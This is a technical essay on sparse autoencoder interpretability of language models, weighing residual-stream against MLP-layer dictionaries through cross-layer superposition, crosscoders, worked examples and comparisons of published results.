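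It's harder to tell how much is wasted. If the variance were spread evenly over all directions, three quarters of it would be in the discarded part, but real activations are not spread evenly. The discarded and kept parts are also related, because the layer computes all 10,000 activations from the same 2,500 numbers. A latent whose direction lies partly in each can reconstruct both at once. So the number of discarded directions shows that some waste is possible, but does not imply that three quarters of the latents are useless.

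One remedy is to keep the neurons as the input but train the decoder to rebuild the MLP output. With a million latents, this dictionary would have 10 billion encoder weights and 2.5 billion decoder weights. Using the MLP output as the input too would reduce the total from 12.5 billion to 5 billion.

### MLP output is just as narrow

The MLP output is as narrow as the residual stream, so a dictionary on it takes the same compute to train and the same space to store. It also wastes nothing on discarded directions. Savings in compute and storage are therefore no reason to prefer the stream to the MLP output, or to transcoders, which have a narrow input and a narrow output.

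Input width also can't explain why later suites favored the stream over the MLP output, since the two are equally wide. Lieberum and colleagues trained smaller dictionaries on both sites in every layer of two models, but trained their dictionaries of a million latents only on the stream. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Gemma Scope 2*, although a million latents on the MLP output would have taken no more compute per dictionary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the stream, the MLP output and the attention output in every layer of Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the team released only stream dictionaries, for the first nine layers. Having only 14 GPUs may explain why they trained fewer dictionaries for that model, but not why they chose the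 stream over the MLP output.

Training one dictionary on the residual stream could still take less compute than training separate ones on the MLP outputs, but only if it needs fewer latents than they do in total. It might, for instance, if several layers contribute to the same feature, which separate dictionaries would have to learn repeatedly. Take a 40-layer model with the widths of the 2023 example. Dictionaries of a million latents for each MLP layer in the first half would have 400 billion weights in total on the neurons, or 100 billion on the MLP outputs. A single dictionary of a million latents at the middle of the stream would have 5 billion. The difference between the stream and the MLP outputs comes entirely from using one million latents instead of 20 million. If the 20 MLP-output dictionaries had 50,000 latents each, they would also have 5 billion weights in total.

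## The argument from features spread across layers

Decomposing the residual stream takes the same compute as decomposing the MLP output, so the case for preferring the stream depends on cross-layer superposition, in which neurons in several layers together represent a feature. Templeton and colleagues described such features as "smeared" across layers and believed that large models contain many of them. They suspected that the problem starts in fairly small models and gets worse with size.

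The argument has five steps and a conclusion:

1. A large model has many more layers than most of its computations have steps.
2. Neighbouring layers can often do the same step equally well, because each one reads the residual stream and adds its result to it.
3. Training therefore leaves many features divided among several layers.
4. One MLP layer contains only its own share of such a feature, and that share may look the same as its share of a different feature.
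5. The residual stream contains the sum of all the shares written so far.

Conclusion: a dictionary trained on the stream can separate features that a dictionary trained on any single MLP layer would confuse.

### Why training might divide a feature

In Anthropic's July 2024 research update, two months after the Sonnet paper, Chris Olah described a hypothetical model with 100 layers whose circuits (chains of features that together carry out a computation) are mostly less than 10 steps deep. Training would do little to confine a feature to layer 10 rather than split it between layers 10 and 11, because the training loss depends only on the model's predictions, which may be just as good either way.

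Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) make the same point in terms of the architecture in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Because every layer adds its output to the stream, two neighbouring layers are "almost parallel branches", except that the later one can also read the earlier one's output. If the later layer doesn't use that output, the two MLP layers act much like two halves of one layer twice as wide, and ordinary superposition would spread a feature over neurons in both halves.

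Some evidence suggests that deep networks have more layers than their individual computations need. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied networks that, like transformers, add each layer's output to a running sum. In a 110-layer network, most of the gradient (the signal that adjusts the weights during training) came through paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. However, these were not language models, and the length of a gradient path isn't the number of steps in a circuit.

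Transformers trained on artificial languages give a closer comparison, because the number of steps is known. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated text from grammars with four levels, where the best way to predict the next token takes seven sequential steps. They measured how similar the representations of translated sentences were at each layer. When they gave the model more than seven layers, the same pattern stretched across the extra layers, so the model did not finish early and leave the rest unused. This fits with several layers sharing a step, but similarity scores can't rule out that the model does each step in one layer and changes little in the layers between.

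How interchangeable neighbouring layers are seems to depend on the model. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, overwrote one layer's weights with another's and measured the change in the model's predictions as a KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. In GPT-2 Medium, the divergence was 2.6 for the first pair of adjacent layers and below 0.1 for the other 22 pairs. In the newer Qwen3-8B, it averaged about 1.1 across adjacent pairs.

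However, overwriting is a stricter test than the argument needs, because two layers can share a feature but contribute to it differently, in which case neither could replace the other. A closer test swaps the two layers, so that both still run but in the opposite order. Garcia found that swapping changed predictions no more than overwriting did in any of the models tested. But a small change only shows that the order of the two layers hardly matters, not that they share any features.

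### Small networks that do divide their features

The clearest evidence that training can split a feature across layers comes from networks built to test this. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network to compute 100 functions, each of which takes an input $x_i$ and returns $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$, with few inputs active at a time. The network had two MLP layers of 25 neurons each, which wrote to a shared residual stream. Each function needs only one layer, so each layer could have computed half of them, but the trained network computed individual functions with neurons from both. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes a follow-up with the same kind of task, in which 51 neurons in three layers computed functions of 102 inputs.

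These networks show that the effect can arise from ordinary training, but not how common it is in language models. They had far fewer neurons than functions, which probably made sharing more likely. The two-layer network's residual stream was also 1,000 wide for only 100 features, making it much less crowded than the stream of a real model.

Anthropic's one published example of this problem before the Sonnet paper was the neuron from its January 2024 update, in a one-layer model trained to keep few neurons active. The neuron had three meanings, and only the rest of the residual stream showed which one applied, so a dictionary trained on the MLP neurons alone could not have separated them. However, the information was split between the neuron and the embedding and attention outputs, not between two MLP layers. The training penalty on active neurons may also have moved information elsewhere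 that an ordinary model would have kept in its neurons.

Anthropic then trained a similar model in which the MLP output replaced the residual stream instead of adding to it, so nothing could bypass the neurons. The model's predictions became much worse, and some neurons still had several meanings. One fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy". The model made sensible predictions in both cases, so the strength of the activation distinguished the two meanings. The residual stream doesn't solve this problem, because two features that differ only in strength along one direction have no separate directions for a dictionary to find.

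### A worked illustration

A made-up example with three features, $f$, $g$ and $h$, shows what summing the layers' outputs achieves. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). The MLP in layer 10 writes a direction $u$ when $f$ is present, and it uses the same neurons to write $u$ for $g$. The MLP in layer 11 writes a direction $v$ for $f$, and also for $h$. Together they add to the stream

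$$x = (f+g)\,u + (f+h)\,v = f\,(u+v) + g\,u + h\,v$$

| Features present | Layer 10 writes | Layer 11 writes | Sum in the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | $u$ | $v$ | $u+v$ |
| $g$ | $u$ | nothing | $u$ |
| $h$ | nothing | $v$ | $v$ |
| $g$ and $h$ | $u$ | $v$ | $u+v$ |

A dictionary trained on layer 10 would have one latent for "$f$ or $g$", and a dictionary trained on layer 11 would have one for "$f$ or $h$". Neither would have a latent for $f$ alone, however large it was. This holds for both the MLP neurons and the MLP outputs, because within each layer the two features activate the same neurons. In the residual stream after layer 11, each of the three features has its own direction.

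An ordinary sparse autoencoder can make use of this. If $u$ and $v$ have length one and are at right angles, these three latents give the correct answer whenever at most one feature is present:

$$\hat f = \text{ReLU}(x\cdot u + x\cdot v - 1), \quad \hat g = \text{ReLU}(x\cdot u - x\cdot v), \quad \hat h = \text{ReLU}(x\cdot v - x\cdot u)$$

The sparsity penalty also favours a separate latent for $f$. With only two latents, for $u$ and $v$, the penalty is $1 + 1 = 2$ (times $\lambda$) each time $f$ occurs. A third latent with the direction $u+v$ gives the same reconstruction and reduces the penalty to the length of $u+v$, which is $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ (times $\lambda$).

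### Sparsity and coincidence

The last row of the table shows where this fails. When $g$ and $h$ occur together, the stream contains the same vector as when $f$ occurs alone, and the autoencoder outputs $f$. No method that uses only this vector could do better. Recovery is possible because features are rare. If each of the three occurs independently on one token in 1,000, then $g$ and $h$ coincide on about one token in a million, and the autoencoder is right about 999 times out of 1,000 when it outputs $f$. But if $h$ occurs on half of the tokens where $g$ occurs, about a third of those outputs are wrong.

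The autoencoder may also learn a latent for $u+v$ when $f$ doesn't exist and $g$ and $h$ are simply two features that often occur together, because adding that latent still lowers the penalty. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues more generally that the output of dictionary learning partly reflects the method's assumptions, not only the network. A residual stream latent that combines the outputs of two layers therefore doesn't prove that the model has a feature in cross-layer superposition.

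### Features that later layers complete

If we train the dictionary on the stream after layer 10 instead of layer 11, $f$ and $g$ both appear as $u$, and the stream is no better than the MLP. Because of this case, Templeton and colleagues conceded that the stream only partly sidesteps the problem. They wrote that such features would "still be impossible to properly interpret".

The residual stream after layer 10 must already contain the information needed to tell $f$ from $g$, because layer 11 reads that stream and writes $v$ for one and not for the other. Perhaps the stream contains the simpler features from which the model computes $f$. A dictionary after layer 10 may find those features, but it can't find a finished direction for $f$ because the model hasn't written one yet.

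How much this matters depends on how many layers each feature spans. Suppose a 100-layer model has a dictionary on the residual stream after layer 50, every feature spans $s$ adjacent layers, and equally many features start at each layer. Of the features that have started by layer 50, a fraction $(s-1)/50$ are unfinished, which is 2% if features span two layers, 18% if they span ten, and 58% if they span 30. In all three cases, a dictionary on one MLP layer would contain only incomplete features. The residual stream therefore avoids most of the problem if features span ten layers or fewer, but not if they typically span 30.

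The limit applies at every layer except the last, where every feature is complete. So cross-layer superposition by itself is a reason to train near the end of the model. Templeton and colleagues needed their separate expectation about abstract features to justify choosing a middle layer.

### A crowded vector

The stream adds the outputs of all earlier layers into one vector of width $d_{\text{model}}$, so it is the kind of bottleneck that Elhage and colleagues expected in 2021 to be hard to interpret. Adding two layers' outputs can also make them impossible to distinguish. If layer 11 had written $u$ for $h$ instead of $v$, $g$ and $h$ would look identical in the stream, but separate dictionaries on the two layers could still separate them.

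A good reply to this worry is that later layers have no access to the separate outputs either, so any two features they can distinguish must differ somewhere in the stream. But a sparse autoencoder may not find every difference that the model can use.

According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a linear map that can read back every combination of active features needs a vector whose width grows nearly with the square of the number active at once. Sparse optimisation, which searches for the smallest set of features that explains the vector, needs a width that grows only in proportion to that number, apart from a logarithmic factor. The stream contains active features from many layers, so that number is likely to be higher there than in one MLP's output. Anthropic's Sonnet dictionaries had up to 300 latents active on an average token, and 300 squared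 is 90,000, which is wider than the streams of most models. This estimate ignores constants that affect the exact width needed, but it suggests that reading features from the stream depends on a nonlinear encoder. An autoencoder has one, though its single matrix and ReLU are weaker than full sparse optimisation.

These results concern a vector at one site. Shi and colleagues found no published bound on how many features a model can represent jointly across layers, so nobody can yet calculate whether the residual stream's extra crowding outweighs the benefit of summing the layers' outputs.

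An autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without finding the directions that make it up. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Korznikov and colleagues in which 3,200 random directions shared a space of 100 dimensions. Two common types of autoencoder, with 3,200 latents each, explained about 67% of the variance but came close to only three of the true directions. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the directions in a similar test, so the result depends heavily on the training method. Random directions are also not much like a language model's features. Still, the Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the residual stream, and we can't tell from that figure alone how many of their latents match the model's features.

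### Where a feature came from

A latent in the middle of the stream also doesn't show which layer computed the feature. Layer 3 could have written the whole feature into the stream, or ten layers could each have added a small part of it. This hardly matters for finding features or for steering the model by changing them, but it matters a great deal for explaining how the model works.

Training a dictionary at every layer helps only partly. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two features persist through five layers and combine to form a third, present in the last three. Separate dictionaries on the stream would contain 13 latents for these three features, most of them copies. One can look for the first layer where a copy appears, but if a feature grows stronger over several layers, the layers may be building it jointly, or one may have produced it and the next ones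 amplified it. Lindsey and colleagues say that telling these apart would require analyzing the circuits involved. Only joint construction is cross-layer superposition, and a feature that merely persists is no reason to avoid the MLP layer that computed it.

### The objection that layers are the wrong unit

If training spreads features across layers, perhaps researchers shouldn't study each layer separately. Braun and colleagues argue that a network's mechanisms don't generally correspond to its neurons, attention heads or layers. Dictionaries describe activations, which those mechanisms produce. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that even after researchers find a representation spread over several layers, they can't easily turn it into a causal account of what the network does.

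Braun and colleagues propose decomposing the network's weights instead. Their method looks for components that add up to the original weights and are each as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input. A component can include weights from several layers. In the two-layer network described above, the method found components that mostly matched the individual functions and used the right neurons in both layers. However, more of them mixed two functions than in a one-layer version.

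Removing the dependence on layers proved difficult. Braun and colleagues measure simplicity by the rank of each weight matrix (roughly, the number of independent directions it acts on). Because every matrix belongs to a layer, the same computation can count as more complex when two layers share it, and they concede that their method still slightly favours components within one layer. Shi and colleagues note that each basic piece in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* lies inside one matrix, so the pieces need grouping afterwards to recover anything that spans layers.

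Scale is the larger obstacle. The first version of the method worked only on toy networks and was sensitive to its settings. By 2026, a successor had decomposed a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters, still far smaller than the models for which researchers have published large sets of dictionaries. In May 2024, nobody could have applied such a method to Claude 3 Sonnet.

The objection is probably right about what a complete explanation of a model would need. But it is a weak criticism of the move from MLP neurons to the residual stream, because it applies at least as strongly to a dictionary trained on a single MLP layer. It is a better criticism of treating the stream as a solution. A dictionary trained halfway through the model still depends on a boundary between two layers, and the model may be only partway through computing some of its features there. A dictionary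 that covers several layers at once, such as a crosscoder, removes that boundary but still decomposes activations.

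## Experiments with dictionaries that cover several layers

Five months after the Sonnet paper, Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders, partly to find out whether language models really do spread features across layers. Finding the same feature at several layers is not enough to show this, because it can get there in three ways:

| Case | What the layers do | Would a dictionary on one MLP layer find the feature? |
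|---|---|---|
| Persistence | One layer writes it, and it stays in the stream | Yes, at the layer that wrote it |
| Amplification | One layer writes it, and later layers read it and write more of it | Yes, at any of those layers |
| Joint formation | Several layers each write a part that is ambiguous by itself | No |

Only features that several layers form jointly are examples of cross-layer superposition. Features that persist from layer to layer support using the residual stream for a different reason: a dictionary halfway through the model can find features that any earlier layer wrote, if they are still present.

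### One dictionary for 18 layers

A crosscoder computes each latent from the activations of all the layers it covers, and then rebuilds all of those activations from the same latents:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W_e^{l} x^{(l)} + b_e\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{(l)} = W_d^{l} f + b_d^{l}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l} \lVert x^{(l)} - \hat{x}^{(l)} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_{l} \lVert W_{d,i}^{l} \rVert_2$$

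Latent $i$ has a separate decoder vector $W_{d,i}^{l}$ for each layer $l$, and the norm of that vector measures how strongly the latent appears there. The penalty sums these norms across layers, so a latent that writes to 18 layers is penalized as much as 18 separate latents would be. This makes the loss comparable with the summed losses of 18 ordinary autoencoders.

Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder with separate per-layer autoencoders on the residual stream of an 18-layer model. For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a substantially lower loss. However, each of its latents has weights for every layer, so training a crosscoder with $F$ latents takes as much compute as training 18 autoencoders with $F$ latents each. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the separate autoencoders to reach the same loss. For a given reconstruction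 error, though, it had far fewer active latents than the separate autoencoders had in total.

Researchers who compared dictionaries covering several layers with separate dictionaries for each layer concluded that the layers share a lot of redundant structure. Features persisting in the residual stream would be enough to produce this redundancy, even if a single MLP layer computed each feature. The comparison is therefore good evidence that separate dictionaries duplicate features, but weak evidence about how those features arose.

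Lindsey and colleagues also restricted each latent to a window of $K$ neighbouring layers. If most features spanned about the same number of layers, widening the window beyond that number should have helped little. Instead, the loss fell fairly steadily as $K$ increased from one layer to all 18. Because no typical span appeared, we can't use this experiment to work out what share of features are still unfinished halfway through a model.

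### Latents that build up gradually

In a random sample of 50 latents, most had their largest decoder norm at one layer and smaller norms before and after it. For some, the norm rose and fell abruptly, but for many it changed gradually and was substantial in most or all layers.

The gradual fade in decoder norm after the peak may be an artifact of rescaling. Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer's activations before training so that every layer counted about equally. The norm of the residual stream tends to grow with depth, and *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) reports this growth in several models. A feature that one layer writes and no later layer changes would then make up a shrinking share of the stream, so its decoder norm would fade after rescaling.

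The gradual rise before the peak has more than one possible explanation. Suppose a latent's norm is 0.3 at one layer, 0.6 at the next and 1.0 at the one after. Each layer may have computed part of the feature, or the first may have computed all of it weakly and the next two amplified it. Both would produce the same norms, so Lindsey and colleagues called gradual formation consistent with cross-layer superposition but not proof of it.

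They also compared each latent's directions at different layers. The directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but most drifted substantially, even across layers where the latent remained strong. Joint formation could explain this drift, but passive persistence can't, because a feature that no layer modifies keeps its direction. In the earlier example with layers 10 and 11, $f$ points along $u$ after layer 10 and along $u+v$ after layer 11, so the cosine similarity between its two directions is 0.71.

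A smaller experiment suggests another cause of drift. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream just before an MLP layer and on that layer's output. The latents fell into three clear groups: those present only in the stream, those present only in the MLP output, and those in both. The shared latents' directions in the two places were only weakly related. The MLP layer seems to pass on many existing features in new directions, which would make them drift even if several layers didn't form them jointly.

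The MLP layer appears to have computed the latents found only in its output. One responds to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs are latents for the individual words. This looks like a complete step of abstraction within a single MLP layer, but the experiment covered only one layer, so the next layer could also do part of the same work.

### Which layers a latent depends on

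A latent's decoder norms show where it writes, but not which layers' activations make it active. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured the two separately. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight residual stream layers from the middle of each of four models, the largest of which was Gemma 2 2B. If $s_l$ is a latent's score at layer $l$, their measure of spread is

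$$c = \frac{\sum_l s_l}{\max_l s_l}$$

which is 1 if everything happens at one layer and 8 if all eight count equally. With decoder norms as the scores, the average was above 7. They then set one layer's input to zero at a time and used the relative change in the latent's activation as the score. The average fell to about 2.

So a typical latent wrote to all eight layers but depended on only one or two. This is a good reason not to treat evenly spread decoder norms as evidence that several layers formed a feature jointly. The layers may still have done so, because once each has added its part, the stream after the last of them contains the whole feature, and a crosscoder can detect it from that layer alone.

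The number of layers a latent depends on also varies with how the crosscoder is trained. Demou and colleagues tied each latent's weights across layers and hid random layers during training, so that latents relying on a single layer would do badly. This roughly doubled the average number of layers a latent depended on. Latents that depended on many layers tended to respond to concepts, such as US states or verbs of advocacy, while those that depended on one tended to respond to digits or closing brackets. But the latents that worked best for classifying text came from a version that tied the weights without hiding any layers. They still depended on only about two layers, so their advantage did not come from drawing on more layers.

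Standard crosscoders scored 13 to 18 F1 points lower than ordinary single-layer autoencoders on the same classification tasks for three of the four models. Lindsey and colleagues had the impression that crosscoder latents were about as interpretable as ordinary ones, but they had not tested this systematically.

### One set of directions for every layer

Lawson and colleagues instead trained a single ordinary autoencoder on residual stream vectors from every layer of a model, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. Each latent has the same direction at every layer, as in the 2021 dictionary of Yun and colleagues. Lawson's team worked mainly with Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on in later layers.

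Most latents were active at many layers over a sample of 10 million tokens, but on a single prompt most were active at only one. A latent might be active at layer 5 for one token and at layer 15 for another.

To measure this, they treated the layer at which a latent is active as a random variable and calculated its variance. Across all tokens, an individual latent's variance was 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents combined. On a single token, it was only about 1% to 10% of the latent's own variance across tokens. Even with percentages this low, some latents can be active at many layers on a single token. If a 24-layer model's total activity were spread evenly over its layers, and the two ratios were 70% and 5%, the average variance on a single token would match equal activity at four or five adjacent layers. Since most latents were active at just one layer, a minority must have been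 active across many more than five.

Features may persist across more layers than their latents' activity suggests, because the autoencoder detects a feature only while its direction stays the same, and the crosscoder results show that directions drift. Each vector could also activate only 32 latents, so a feature still in the stream could go undetected because others had become stronger. To correct for drift, Lawson and colleagues used pretrained linear maps to translate each layer's activations towards the coordinates of the last layer. On single prompts, latents then stayed active across somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern remained.

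The autoencoder in this experiment takes one layer's vector at a time, so the experiment did not test joint formation. Lawson and colleagues considered joining the vectors from all layers end to end because they thought this might suit cross-layer superposition better. They decided against it because a single set of latents for all layers would not show how information moves between layers.

### Matching latents between neighbouring layers

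One can also train a separate dictionary for each layer and look for copies afterwards. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) took this approach in *Mechanistic Permutability*, using Google DeepMind's dictionaries of about 16,000 latents for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. They paired every latent at one layer with a latent at another, choosing the pairs that minimised the total difference between their weights. A language model then judged whether written descriptions of the paired latents meant the same thing.

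When matching started from layer 10, 12 or 20, the meanings of paired latents diverged gradually but remained noticeably similar for about five layers. Before layer 10, almost no pairs had the same meaning. This was at least partly because the dictionaries' L0 jumped between 59 and 141 in the first few layers. Matching improved when Balagansky and colleagues chose dictionaries with more similar L0.

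They also used the pairs to skip a layer. They encoded the stream at one layer, assigned each latent's activation to its partner at the next, and decoded the result there. From layer 10 onwards, this only slightly worsened the model's predictions. But reusing the earlier layer's reconstruction without any matching worked about as well, so the test shows that neighbouring stream vectors are similar and provides little evidence about individual features.

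The method must match every latent, including those for features that the later layer has just computed, so it probably underestimates how many layers the other features last. Even so, a span of about five layers weakens the argument that the stream is a record of everything earlier layers have done. The vector halfway through a 26-layer model is the sum of all earlier outputs, but a dictionary trained there may not contain recognisable versions of most features from the first few layers.

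The features that persist most clearly may be the least relevant to MLP layers. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares automatically written explanations of matched latents in layers 5 and 6. The explanations had a similarity of 0.68 when the latents' directions were very similar and 0.16 when the match was weak. The strong matches were overwhelmingly latents for a single token, often a name such as "Cruz" or "Scott". The token's embedding is in the residual stream from the start, so these features can persist without any MLP layer computing them.

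### Removing what an earlier layer predicts

If much of a later layer's stream is carried over from earlier layers, one can subtract that part before training an autoencoder. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear map (plus a constant) from the stream at one layer to the stream several layers later, and trained the later autoencoder only on what the map failed to predict. Subtracting the map's prediction removes features that persist, as well as those that later layers strengthen or rotate linearly. To reconstruct the full activation, they added the autoencoder's output to the prediction from the earlier layer.

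Dictionaries of 65,536 latents were trained on four layers of Pythia-1.4B, spaced six apart, and on several sets of layers in Gemma 2 9B, with the layers in each set spaced four, six or eight apart.

| Measure | Ordinary autoencoders | Trained on the unpredicted part |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, Pythia | 0.82 to 0.90 | 0.78 to 0.86 |
| Similarity between decoder directions, Pythia (80 active latents) | 0.222 | 0.189 |
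| Classification accuracy from five latents, Pythia (40 active latents) | 0.849 | 0.879 |
| Classification accuracy from one latent, Gemma | 0.786 | 0.840 |
| Rise in prediction loss when reconstructions replace all selected layers, Gemma | 1.59 to 2.37 | 0.74 to 1.09 |

The new dictionaries explained less of the variance than ordinary autoencoders but disturbed Gemma about half as much. On Pythia, with replacements applied in sequence, they did better only when at least 160 latents were active per layer. They did worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier without harming the useful information. Poduval and colleagues concluded that ordinary autoencoders waste capacity relearning what earlier layers already contain.

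Their method also bears on joint formation, though it wasn't designed to. In the earlier example, subtracting what the stream after layer 10 predicts leaves a remainder along $v$ for both $f$ and $h$, so a dictionary can no longer separate them by direction. Subtracting the earlier layer thus brings back the problem that summing the layers was meant to solve.

Dictionaries trained on the unpredicted part mostly did better at classification. They should have done worse if many important features were split in this way on either side of the selected layers. This is mild evidence that such features are not very common, or at least that these tasks don't need them. The evidence is only mild because the selected layers were at least four apart, so a feature formed jointly by two neighbouring layers would usually fall between two selected layers and be complete by the second.

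### Looking for joint formation directly

A direct test would remove the part of a feature that one layer writes and check whether the next layer still writes its own part. If the later layer was only amplifying the feature, its contribution should shrink, because it has lost its input. If the two layers were working in parallel, the later layer's contribution should stay about the same.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment on a real language model in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. For each latent in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, they looked for latents with similar directions in the stream one layer earlier, the MLP output and the attention output. A match only in the earlier stream suggests that the feature was carried over, and a match only in the MLP or attention output suggests that it is new. They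 called a feature "processed" if it had matches in both the earlier stream and one of the two outputs. After layer 18, new features from the MLP became less common and carried-over features became more common.

They then subtracted one matching latent at a time from the activations at layers 6, 12 and 18 and measured how much the target latent weakened. It weakened more when it had only one active match than when it had several. Many latents in the stream therefore receive support from more than one source.

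This could be joint formation, but the result would be the same if the MLP layer only strengthened an existing feature, because that also counts as a second source. Laptev and colleagues measured the target latent after the whole layer, not the MLP's own contribution after removing the earlier latent. Matching by direction is also likely to miss features built up over many layers, which matter most here. If ten layers each write an equal part of a feature in unrelated directions, the finished direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.32 with each part.

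In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported what they called significant evidence of cross-layer representations in attention. They trained autoencoders on value vectors, which hold the information that attention heads can copy from one token position to another. One autoencoder was trained on layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model together, and two others were trained on one layer each. For the same error, the joint autoencoder needed roughly half as many active latents as the other two combined. But value vectors are linear functions of the residual stream (again ignoring normalisation). If most features in the stream at layer 4 were still there at layer 10, a joint dictionary would need one active latent for each of them instead of two, also saving about half. The result therefore fits features persisting between layers at least as well as it fits features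 forming jointly across them, and it concerns attention, not MLP layers.

Clear cases of joint formation still come only from toy networks, such as one by Braun and colleagues in which two MLP layers compute 100 functions. Researchers know what such a network should compute and can trace each function through its weights. Braun and colleagues measured each neuron's share in a function by multiplying how strongly the input feeds into the neuron by how strongly the neuron affects the matching output. In an ablation test on the one-layer version, they removed half of the components their method had found. This did little harm when they kept the component for the active input, and much more when they removed it. They reported closely matching results for two layers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* extends the approach to three layers, where the original method had worked poorly.

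Even these networks may not be examples of cross-layer superposition in the usual sense. Superposition depends on features being rarely active. Braun and colleagues suspected that their networks' solutions might depend on rare activation less than expected, but their experiments did not establish whether this was true. They used a separate name, compressed computation, to avoid confusion.

As of September 2026, the evidence from language models was still consistent with both readings. In their survey, Shi and colleagues distinguish a feature that persists from one that several layers form jointly, and repeat the warning that a feature could form early and grow stronger later. They also rank claims about features by the evidence each requires. A successful probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but a claim about how the model computes something requires changing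 a feature and measuring the effect. Joint formation is a claim about computation, and nobody appears to have published such a test across the MLP layers of a language model.

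## Dictionaries trained on both sites and compared

If cross-layer superposition is common, a dictionary trained on the residual stream should find features that a dictionary trained on one MLP layer misses. Researchers can test this by training both kinds on the same model, but few such comparisons have been published, and most used the MLP output instead of the MLP neurons that Anthropic moved away from. The results also depend heavily on the measure, because reconstructing one layer's activations is a different task from reconstructing the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream.

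### Anthropic's four-layer model

The comparison closest to Anthropic's own decision appeared in its April 2024 research update, a month before the Sonnet paper. Anthropic listed six dictionaries for one layer of a four-layer model, three trained on MLP neurons and three on the residual stream. Each had 131,072 latents and was trained for 200,000 steps. Only the site and the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ varied.

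| Site | Penalty $\lambda$ | L0 | Normalised error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 2 | 264.0 | 0.068 | 0.968 |
| MLP neurons | 5 | 69.9 | 0.125 | 0.929 |
| MLP neurons | 10 | 26.5 | 0.185 | 0.884 |
| Residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 0.957 |
| Residual stream | 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 0.904 |
| Residual stream | 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 0.839 |

At a penalty of 5, Anthropic's recommended default, the MLP dictionary has the lower error and recovers more of the model's loss. But it also uses twice as many latents per token, which tends to lower the error at any site.

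At similar sparsity the order reverses. The MLP dictionary with a penalty of 10 has an L0 of 26.5, fairly close to the stream dictionary's 33.2 at a penalty of 5, and it does worse on both measures. Its lower L0 explains some of that gap. Interpolating between the MLP rows (on a logarithmic scale for L0) gives an error of about 0.171 at an L0 of 33, against 0.163 for the stream dictionary. The gap is wider at an L0 of about 82, where the error is roughly 0.119 for the MLP dictionary and 0.095 for the stream dictionary.

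Comparing rows with the same penalty is misleading because the penalty has a different weight at each site. Before training, Anthropic rescaled the activations so that their average length was $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the width of the site. If we write $x = \sqrt{n}\,u$, so that $u$ has a length of about one at either site, and divide the whole loss by $n$, it becomes

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}}{n} = \lVert u - \hat{u} \rVert_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_i g_i$$

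where $g_i$ is the strength of latent $i$ on the new scale. The effective penalty is $\lambda/\sqrt{n}$, so it is weaker at a wider site. If the MLP layer was four times as wide as the stream, which is usual, a penalty of 10 on the neurons weighs as much as a penalty of 5 on the stream. Those are the two rows that have similar sparsity.

Anthropic warned that L0, which is used here to match the rows, can be unstable. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the error by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%. By the same interpolation, an MLP dictionary would need an L0 of about 38 to match the residual stream's error at an L0 of 33, a difference well below 30%. It would need an L0 of about 140 to match the stream's error at 82, a difference that is harder to attribute to this instability.

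The errors aren't quite comparable either. Each is relative to the activations at its own site, and the error for the neurons includes error along directions that $W_{\text{out}}$ discards, which is harmless. So the table suggests that the stream is somewhat easier to describe sparsely, at least in this small model, but a lower error at one site doesn't mean that its dictionary captures more of what the model uses.

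### What "loss recovered" measures

The last column of the table is meant to capture the effect on the model. To calculate it, researchers replace the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction while the model runs, and see how much worse its predictions get. Anthropic's update does not define the baseline for this column. The usual definition, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues trace to Anthropic's 2023 paper in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), is

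$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}(\hat{x}) - \text{CE}(x)}{\text{CE}(0) - \text{CE}(x)}$$

where CE is the model's prediction loss (cross-entropy) with the original activations $x$, with their reconstruction $\hat{x}$, or with the activations set to zero. A dictionary scores 1 if it does no harm and 0 if it does as much harm as deleting the site.

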